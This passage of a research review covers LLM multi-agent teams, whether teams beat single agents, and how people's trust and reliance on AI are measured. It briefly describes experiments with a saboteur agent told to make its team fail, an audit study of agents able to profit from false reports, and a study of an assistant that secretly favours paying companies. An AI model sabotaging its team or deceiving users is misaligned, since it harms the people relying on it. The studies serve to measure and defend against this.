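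A tie is still a poor result, because the team used more computation. It ran four models through several turns each, while the best member answered once. Discussion did help compared with a majority vote. On HLE, a vote without discussion scored 14%, half the discussing team's score, so the weaker members must often have switched to a better answer. On MATH-500, discussion added only two points to the vote's score. One possible reason is that the weaker members of the HLE team could follow a good argument, while two members of the mathematics team were much older models that perhaps could not.

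Teams that knew which member was the expert beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers used the answer key to pick the expert for each question, help no team would get in practice.

Naming the expert let the researchers split the shortfall into the team's failure to find the expert, measured by how much naming the expert improved performance, and its failure to use the expert, measured by the shortfall that remained. They conclude that the main problem is using the expert, and their experiments with ranking tasks strongly support this.

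In one of these tasks, a team whose spacecraft has crashed on the Moon ranks 15 items by their importance for survival. The researchers gave one member the official expert reasoning and scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. The expert alone was off by a total of about 15 places. Teams were off by 25.1 when they did not know who the expert was and 25.4 when they did. A similar task about a fire on a yacht gave similar results. Naming the expert helped more in a task about a student election, but it closed less than half of the gap between the team and its expert. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human groups matched their expert once they knew who it was.

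The benchmark results are less one-sided. Naming the expert recovered 12 of the 16 points lost on MATH-500, 9 of 11.3 on SimpleQA and 7 of 12.8 on GPQA Diamond, so on these three benchmarks teams lost more by failing to identify the expert than by failing to use the expert's knowledge. The opposite was true on HLE and MMLU Pro. The type of answer may explain part of the difference from the ranking tasks, since a team can compromise on an item's rank but not on a multiple-choice answer. The models also differed, as the ranking tasks used only GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were small models even when the study began.

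### Why compromise hurts, and whom it protects

In one discussion of the Moon task, the other members wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert refused, explaining that the crew was on the sunlit side of the Moon and that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another member praised these points and then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro categorize the turns in the teams' conversations, and found that teams did worse the more their members proposed compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the shortfall in the Moon task and 0.69 in the election task). Teams did better when non-experts deferred to the expert, and worse when the expert gave way. The correlations in the yacht task were in the same direction but were not significant.

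Two further experiments make it more likely that compromise causes the problem. When all four members had the expert's information, the team was 16.2 places off in the Moon task, about as good as one expert alone, so discussion itself was not introducing many errors. The researchers also searched automatically for a better prompt. The best one told the other members that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly, which left little reason for a discussion. It reduced the team's error from 23.2 places to 16.8, closing two-thirds of the gap with the expert, who was 13.6 places off in that test.

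Larger teams fell further behind their expert. The researchers tried teams of two, four and eight, and the correlation between size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the three ranking tasks. However, each team had only one expert, so adding members also reduced the expert's share of the team from a half to an eighth. The result shows that adding non-experts dilutes expertise, but larger teams might not do worse if the new members knew something useful.

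The same habit limits the damage a bad member can do. Suppose a team of four averages its members' rankings, giving each the same weight. If the expert ranks an item first and the others rank it ninth, the average is seventh, only a quarter of the way from the others' ranking to the expert's. If a saboteur ranks an item last, at 15th, and the others rank it third, the average is sixth, which is again only a quarter of the way to the saboteur's ranking.

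In the experiments, one member received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to make the team fail. Performance fell very little at any team size. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise diluted the saboteur's influence, though they ran only three trials per condition and did not test a saboteur who pretended to be the expert. A team that had learned to copy its expert would be more vulnerable to such a saboteur. To both use an expert and resist a saboteur, a team must identify them and give them different weights, as in the weighted voting described earlier.

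### Work that splits and work that does not

In the experiments above, every member works on the same problem. Teams have more to gain when members can do different parts of a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that debate as equals, agents under a coordinator, and agents that have a coordinator but can also talk to one another.

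| Task | Change in score from using a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, and each range covers the different team designs. In financial analysis, the score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. Such work divides well because agents can study different parts of the question at once. In the crafting game, a single agent can make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone to the grid and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third agent's work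 was necessary, and their messages to each other used up steps that the team needed for the task.

Computer scientists have a formula for how much dividing work can help. Amdahl's law states that if a fraction $p$ of a job can run in parallel, then $n$ workers can finish it at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

times as fast as one. With five workers, the limit is about 3.6 for a job that is 90% parallel and 1.2 for a job that is 20% parallel. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many of these depended on earlier ones. Teams sped up the highly parallel jobs most and gained almost nothing on the highly sequential ones, as the law predicts, but they usually stayed below the limit.

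Results also depended on who divided the work. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Agents in these self-organised teams edited the same file at the same time, rewrote one another's work and started tasks before the ones they depended on were finished. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. One advantage of self-organised teams was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones.

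These teams gained speed by using more computation. On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

A job may also combine parallel and sequential work. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, simulated wildfires in which up to 50 firefighters, drones, helicopters and bulldozers, each run by a language model, had to work together. Drones can search different areas at the same time, but an agent has to find the fire before a helicopter can bring a crew to it. Their system, ORCH, builds a different hierarchy for each mission. One type of manager hands out tasks that can be done in parallel, and another divides the mission into phases and starts each one when the last is complete.

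ORCH scored 64% higher on average than four earlier team systems across 25 missions and eight language models when a human expert designed the hierarchies. That comparison favours ORCH, since the expert had studied each mission in advance. A fairer figure is the 44% improvement when language models designed the hierarchies. These models tended to create too many managers and layers, and did better when a second model criticised their designs. The study compares teams only with other teams, so it shows that organisation matters but not that any of these teams would beat a single agent in charge of all the vehicles.

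### Better rules or a better model

Someone whose team performs badly can replace its members with a stronger model or change how they work together. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares these options. Han defines an *institution* as the rules that determine who sees which information, which reports the group accepts, how it updates its shared record and how that record reaches the decision-maker.

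In one experiment, each of 16 cards contained a clue about which of 12 answers was correct, and no single card was enough to identify it. Four workers, all using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, received four cards each and copied out the clues in a fixed format. A set of rules checked each copy against the original card and put the valid ones in a shared table, from which a fifth call to the model chose the answer. This team beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which worked without these rules, by 58 percentage points.

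The comparison gave both sides the same number of model calls but not the same number of tokens. The rules also accounted for much of the result, because a complete table left only one possible answer. Han's further tests show that the improvement came from covering more of the cards. With three workers and two cards each, accuracy was only 26% because many decisive clues never reached the table, and even a better model could not have reasoned from those missing clues. Accuracy was 96% with four cards per worker and 100% with all 16 cards covered.

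In another experiment, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting and debate preserved the mistake, whereas checking each report against its source put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one. The content of the check mattered more than having a check. A rule that accepted any correctly formatted report let a false one through, and replacing it with a rule that compared reports with the evidence raised accuracy by 50 points. Comparing reports with the evidence is a form of calibrated trust that the team's designer builds into the rules. It makes a report's influence depend on whether the evidence supports it rather than on how many members repeat it.

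Han also simulated simple agents that could gain from false reports. Auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. Penalties of any size made no difference if the audit could not distinguish false reports from true ones. When Han put real language models in a similar position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not show whether audits would change their behaviour.

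Kim and colleagues likewise found that teams with a coordinator contained errors better than agents working separately. Separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The separate agents were also a weak comparison, because the program that combined their work joined their outputs without comparing answers or taking a vote.

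### Equal computation

A fair test of teamwork gives the single agent as much computation as the team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that required linking several facts. Each team had as many *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, as the single agent. Across the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 model families, single agents did as well as the teams or better.

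The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If one agent reads a document and sends a summary to another, the second agent can't learn more about the document than the summary contains. A single agent that made perfect use of everything it had read would therefore have no reason to split the work. Real models don't make perfect use of long documents, so teams may still help.

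A single line of reasoning may also reach a point where more computation no longer helps. *WybeCoder* is a system for writing programs with proofs of correctness, and one version divides a problem into subgoals for several agents. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that giving more computation to one copy of this team worked better than starting a second, independent copy until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, this point came at about 22 calls. The subgoal team could evidently make good use of far more computation on one problem, but this does not show that it would do better with a small budget.

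Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a team of agents with a single agent in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one looked up and changed records, and one advised on company policy. The team was limited to five or six times as many tokens as a single agent typically wrote. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average. Even without the limit, it at best equalled the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

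That team had a serious design fault. The planner could not see the definitions of the records agent's tools, and the records agent carried out only a quarter of the planner's orders exactly as written. Some orders named tools that did not exist. Yang and Shi's fix raised the share of orders carried out exactly to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment with it. Their result is good evidence against dividing knowledge this way, but weaker evidence against teams in customer service generally.

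The studies differ a good deal in how much computation the single agent received:

| Study | Single-agent baseline | Was computation equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Riedl | None | Does not apply |
| *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* | Each member, answering once | No, the team used far more |
| Kim and colleagues | One agent with the same model | Equal limits on the total number of steps |
| *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* | One agent doing every task | No, the team usually used more |
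| Ji and colleagues | None | Does not apply |
| Han | A larger model without the rules | Equal calls, but not equal tokens |
| *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* | One agent | Yes, equal thinking tokens |
| Yang and Shi | One agent with the same model | No, the team typically used about three to six times as much |

Kim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that teams can help beyond the extra computation they use, but they limited computation only loosely. Yang and Shi point out that teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and that Kim and colleagues describe no strict limit on tokens for each attempt. The 81% improvement in financial analysis is probably too large to come from extra computation alone, though a test with equal tokens would settle this.

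### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent gets about 45% of a task right. Teammates have more errors to correct when the agent is weak, but they mostly give a strong agent extra messages to read. In 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four team designs would help.

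The number deserves little confidence because, as Yang and Shi note, the statistical effect behind it disappears after correcting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The tasks also make it hard to separate the effect of a single agent's strength from the effect of how easily the work divides. Single agents scored 34.9% in financial analysis, which splits easily, and 56.8% in the crafting game, which does not. Either difference could explain why teams succeeded at financial analysis and failed at the crafting game.

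In customer service, the single agent scored clearly below 45% in only two of Yang and Shi's combinations. Under the rule, a team should have helped in both, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Evidently, a team doesn't always outdo a weak single agent, at least when its members can't see the information they need to coordinate.

Han's experiments give some support to the broader idea that stronger models need less organisation. In three tests, Han gave recent models raw information and measured how much they gained from rules that organised it. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in any test, because it could already do the organising itself. The tests were small and artificial, with ten trials of each kind, but they suggest that a team design worth using with one generation of models may waste computation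 with the next.

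## Questionnaires and behavioural measures of trust

Researchers can measure trust in a team by asking people about it, watching what they do, or recording how their bodies react. To find out whether members trust one another about as much as they should, researchers also need to know how often each member is right.

### The most widely used questionnaire

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. According to the guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the distrust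 ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 ratings into a single trust score.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale works for AI. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read a short story about an AI system that had served them well or badly. A medical diagnosis app scored 4.66 on average when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had not. The scale also picked up dishonesty. An assistant that recommended phone plans scored 5.09 if it ranked them by quality and 2.83 if it put the plans of paying companies first without telling the user. These scores were mostly unrelated to people's general tendency to trust others, so a manager who trusts colleagues easily will not necessarily trust a reviewer agent.

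The scores strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. However, participants had only read about the system and gave both answers in the same sitting, which weakens the evidence. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions.

Twelve questions are too many to ask after every task, so McGrath and colleagues also tested a three-question version, which asks whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. The short version distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale, but it cannot show why a system is bad. The phone-plan assistant scored 2.66 when it was incompetent and 2.92 when it was dishonest. Someone running a team would want to know which problem an assistant has, because better data might fix incompetence but not a hidden commercial interest.

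### One dimension or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, and one of the two systems failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot stated that the sky is brown.

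The researchers then compared a statistical model in which all 12 answers reflect a single quality with one that treats trust and distrust as separate qualities. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum, the single-quality model scored 0.887 and the two-quality model 0.952. On another index, where lower is better and 0.06 is the usual maximum, they scored 0.157 and 0.103, so neither model met that limit.

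Trust and distrust were closely related, with a correlation of −0.70, but they differed in how they related to emotions. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust and only −0.17 with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend two separate scores. A release manager who finds the reviewer agent very dependable but is also very suspicious of it might answer 6 to every question. The usual method would give this manager a score of 4.33, close to the 4 of a manager with no strong views who answers 4 throughout. The suspicious manager might rely on the agent for routine changes but refuse to use it for security, and a middling score would not show this.

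McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but interpret them more cautiously, because people may respond differently to negatively worded statements, whatever their content. They consider the full scale fit for measuring trust in AI because its items are highly consistent with one another. Consistency alone doesn't show that the items measure a single quality, since two strongly correlated qualities would also produce it.

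Newer questionnaires are designed to measure trust and distrust separately. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a questionnaire with one set of items for trust and another for distrust. In its validation study, trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.79, more strongly than in the older scale, so most people who scored high on one scored low on the other. The distrust items are still useful for finding the exceptions. Other questionnaires have separate items on a system's capability and benevolence, which would help to tell an incompetent assistant from a dishonest one. Scharowski and colleagues object that these questionnaires measure how trustworthy a system seems rather than trust itself.

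### What a rating can be compared with

A trust rating of 5 out of 7 does not naturally correspond to any particular level of accuracy, so nobody can say whether it is too high for a reviewer agent that is right 90% of the time. Ratings are more informative when the same person rates several partners whose reliability the researcher controls.

Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes an experiment of this kind with 161 students and the same set-up as the drone simulation mentioned earlier. When one of the four drones was unreliable, students who had not been told this gave all four similar trust ratings. Students who knew the drones' accuracy and received feedback after each decision rated the unreliable drone lower, so their trust had better resolution. Shaw reports that this did not improve their performance, so a questionnaire alone would have wrongly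 suggested that the information had solved the problem.

Average trust scores can also mislead. The National Academies report that when highly reliable automation fails, people tend to split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group, so a mean score between the two would describe almost nobody.

Small changes in wording also matter. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they borrow, and researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of trust measurement, recommends keeping the original wording where possible and stating exactly whom or what people are judging. The same manager could give opposite answers to "Do you trust AI?" and "Do you trust this agent to find security faults?"

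### Two users who accept the same number of answers

Behaviour is easier to compare with a system's record. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two users, Ana and Ben, each accept 80 of its answers. Ana accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, while Ben accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

Ana and Ben both accept the AI's answers as often as the AI is right, so on average their reliance matches its accuracy. But Ana accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, whereas Ben accepts 80% of each. In the terms used earlier, Ana's reliance has good resolution, while Ben's has none, because he would do as well on average by accepting 80 answers at random.

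Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves the right one, so Ana makes 92 correct decisions (76 accepted and 16 corrected). Ben makes 68, fewer than the 80 he would have made by accepting every answer. A study that measured only how often people accept the AI's answers would rate the two users as equally well calibrated.

### Measures that need a first answer

The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, which is 80% for both users. It has another weakness besides ignoring who is right. Ana may have accepted many answers that she would have given anyway, in which case the AI changed nothing. To find out, researchers ask people to answer once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose that Ana and Ben gave the same first answers:

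| Before the advice | Cases | Ana ends with the AI's answer | Ben ends with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| User wrong, AI right | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| User right, AI wrong | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| User and AI both wrong | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The *switching rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. Ana and Ben each disagreed with the AI in 36 cases and switched in 16, so both have a switching rate of 44%. The AI usually helped Ana and usually misled Ben, but the switching rate does not capture this difference.

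Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios that do show this:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user switched to right advice}}{\text{cases in which the user was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user kept a right answer}}{\text{cases in which the user was right and the advice wrong}}$$

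RAIR stands for *relative AI reliance* and RSR for *relative self-reliance*. Ana's RAIR is 16/20, or 80%, and her RSR is 16/16, or 100%. Ben's are 4/20, or 20%, and 4/16, or 25%. Ben does worse than someone who chooses at random. When he and the AI disagree, he follows it 75% of the time when it is wrong and only 20% of the time when it is right. The 60 cases in which he and the AI were both right from the start had hidden this.

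*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports these ratios and one summary figure, the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct decision. Ana's share is 32 out of 36, or 89%, and Ben's is 8 out of 36, or 22%.

When the answer is a number, people can also go part of the way towards the advice. The *weight of advice* measures how far they go:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

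If a manager expects a repair to take 10 hours, the AI estimates 20 and the manager settles on 14, the weight of advice is 4/10, or 0.4. It is 0.4 whether the repair really takes 20 hours, in which case the manager moved too little, or 10, in which case the manager should not have moved at all. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it gives little information when the answers are categories.

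Campagner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate can overstate how much people rely on an AI. They analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but agreement after the advice was often not much higher than before it. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, the largest increase in any study was 0.27. In the study of MRI scans, the odds that a clinician would keep a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds of switching to the right one.

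### How to read the two ratios

Either ratio can mislead on its own. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never does has the reverse. People show judgement when they follow correct advice more often than incorrect advice.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its decision. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about only half of them, although its overall accuracy was 86%.

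| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (switched to right advice) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR (kept a right answer) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched to wrong advice (100% minus RSR) | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Without explanations, participants switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice (third row), which suggests that they were mostly keeping their own answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the gap between the two switching rates widened from about 1 percentage point to 8. This is a modest improvement in resolution, and the increase in RAIR behind it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

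Stated trust barely changed, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no effect of explanations. Experiments in which people choose whether to delegate work also show gaps between what they say about an AI and how they use it.

The ratios have some limits of their own:

- They leave out cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, such as the four in Ana's table. A team can lose a lot through shared errors, as the voting models showed.
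- They use only some of the data. In the hotel experiment, the AI was wrong on eight reviews and participants alone were right about 55% of the time, so each person's RSR rested on roughly four cases. One different decision could change it by 25 percentage points.
- They count all errors equally, whatever the stakes.
- Having to commit to an answer first may itself change how people treat the advice. At work, people often see the AI's answer before they have one of their own.

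### What studies of reliance actually measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They found no agreed set of measures:

| Measure | Number of the 22 studies | What it shows about reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | Whether the outcome was good, but not whether the AI caused it |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Whether people accepted wrong advice |
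| RAIR | 10 | Whether people switched to right advice |
| RSR | 9 | Whether people resisted wrong advice |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Whether people rejected right advice |
| Agreement rate | 8 | How often people ended up with the AI's answer |
| Switching rate | 8 | How often the AI changed people's minds |

This probably makes the field look better than it is, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, which cannot show whether reliance was appropriate. The review gives no figure for how common such studies are, but even among the experiments chosen for their better measures, about ten judged reliance only by comparing the advice with the final decision. By that method, Ana over-relied in 4 of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, but the AI never misled her, because in all four she had already given the same wrong answer. Most of these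 experiments could have distinguished such cases from those in which the AI changed a person's answer, because 20 of the 22 recorded people's first answers.

The word "trust" covers several of these measurements. By the review's count, five of the experiments used a scale of trust in automation and four others asked for a trust rating. Some researchers call such ratings *perceived trust* and use *demonstrated trust* for behaviour such as following advice. Campagner and colleagues object to treating behaviour as a stand-in for trust, because trusting a partner differs from believing that it is right in a particular case. An increase in trust may therefore mean a warmer attitude in one paper and more frequent switching in another.

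The experiments also differ from most work in teams. Twenty of the 22 used laypeople, seven only simulated the AI, and most used tasks with a fixed right answer, where people could either accept or reject the AI's answer. In a team, a reviewer agent's report might identify eight real faults, raise one false alarm and make a useful suggestion. A manager can accept some of the report and rewrite the rest, and none of the measures above provides a way to score the result.

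### Bodily signals and cooperation

Some researchers look for physical signs of trust, using cameras to track gaze and sensors to record heart rate, sweating or electrical activity in the brain. These methods can take measurements from moment to moment without interrupting the work. Scharowski and colleagues cite brain-imaging research that links trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. The signals are hard to interpret, because a manager's heart may race over a suspicious report or a deadline. Gaze is easier to interpret, since a manager who never looks at the code is not checking it, but the reason could be trust or tiredness. Like questionnaires, these methods need a separate record of when the AI was right.

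Trust in a team affects whether members cooperate as well as whether they take advice. The National Academies recommend measuring cooperation too, for example with "strain tests", in which one member can help another only by giving something up. A release manager who delays another job to give the reviewer agent more time shows a kind of trust that an agreement rate doesn't measure. Studies of trust between AI agents often measure how much one agent verifies another's work, which doesn't require asking a program about its attitudes.

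### Surveys of people who work with AI

Surveys about trust can reach far more people than experiments usually do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 developers in 2025. Of those who answered, 84% used AI tools in their work or planned to, but more distrusted the accuracy of the tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). Use is therefore a poor guide to attitude. Someone can use a tool every day and check everything it produces, or use it only for tasks where mistakes are easy to spot.

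The survey can't show whether the developers distrust their tools too much. That depends on how often each tool is right on the work each developer gives it, and the survey combines people who use different tools for different work. A developer whose tool fails on a third of tasks would have good reason to distrust it, but the same distrust would be excessive if the tool almost never failed. Even if the share of developers who trust AI equalled the share of its answers that are right, their trust could still be misplaced, because the trusting developers could be the ones with the worst tools.

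Questions about behaviour come a little closer to measuring calibration. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. Under the threshold rule, skipping a check makes sense when errors are rare or do little harm, so these figures don't prove over-trust. The 56% includes both people who made one mistake in a thousand uses and people who make one every week. People can report only the mistakes they noticed, so those who check least may report the fewest.

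To show that trust is miscalibrated, researchers would need to link each person's answers to a sample of that person's work with the AI, and find out which outputs were right, which ones the person accepted or checked, and what consequences the errors had. An employer that keeps records of its AI agents' work could do this for a few hundred tasks, and would learn more about whether its staff trust the agents too much than from a survey of thousands of people.

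## Experiments with people and AI working together

Hundreds of experiments have tested whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, though often without measuring how well the AI does by itself. A smaller set of experiments looks at what shapes people's trust in the AI and whether better-placed trust improves the results.

### What people and AI achieve together

The largest overview is a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of earlier experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The experiments measured anything from accuracy to speed to creative quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, *Hedges' g*:

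$$g \approx \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the two groups, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. The full formula also has a small correction for experiments with few participants. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 20. A g of 0.5 then means that people with AI average 70.

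People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53. On the imaginary test, that is a gain of about 11 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time.

Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with an average g of −0.35, or 7 points on the imaginary test. On average, the pairs did not achieve strong synergy, which in this research means doing better than both. The same researchers had found this pattern before in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that mostly used older kinds of AI.

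| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The shortfall looks larger in the newer analysis, but the intervals overlap, and the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without eight experiments with outlying results. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments showed larger gains. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

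The results behind these averages also varied widely. In both comparisons of the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. A hospital deciding whether its radiologists should work with a particular AI therefore learns little from the average. In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The pair outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

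AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had an AI model from a different company recheck random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With only 30 papers checked, up to about one paper in ten could still contain such errors. Different models can also make the same mistakes, and the researchers call their own checks a sanity check.

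### Why the pair falls short

Poor reliance on the AI may be one reason these pairs underperform. In more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If the AI is better at the task, every mistaken override lowers the pair's performance, and the person has to make up for it by catching the AI's errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

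A rough calculation supports this. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, exactly one of the two would have been right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. On the birds, when exactly one of the two was right, people must have chosen the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

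Other explanations are possible, and several may be true at once:

- The person may have nothing to add. If the AI is right on every case that the person gets right, no amount of good judgement can lift the pair above the AI.
- Most experiments have both partners do the whole task, so one of them is redundant whenever they agree.
- The comparison is slightly tilted against the pair. It uses whichever of two measured scores came out higher, and the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have been lucky.
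- Many participants were crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. In the 2026 analysis they gained less from AI than other people did.

The second explanation suggests dividing the work in advance. If a release manager handles faults that involve two processes at once, and a reviewer agent handles arithmetic, nobody has to decide case by case whom to believe. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way, too few to show much. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons (p = 0.005 against people alone and p = 0.031 against the better partner). But they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so the second result could easily be due to chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that split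 easily.

### A quiz in which the team beat everyone

Researchers need to know who was right in each case before the partners conferred to distinguish poor reliance from a partner having nothing to add. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded this in two quiz tournaments. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 AIs identified only by nicknames. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

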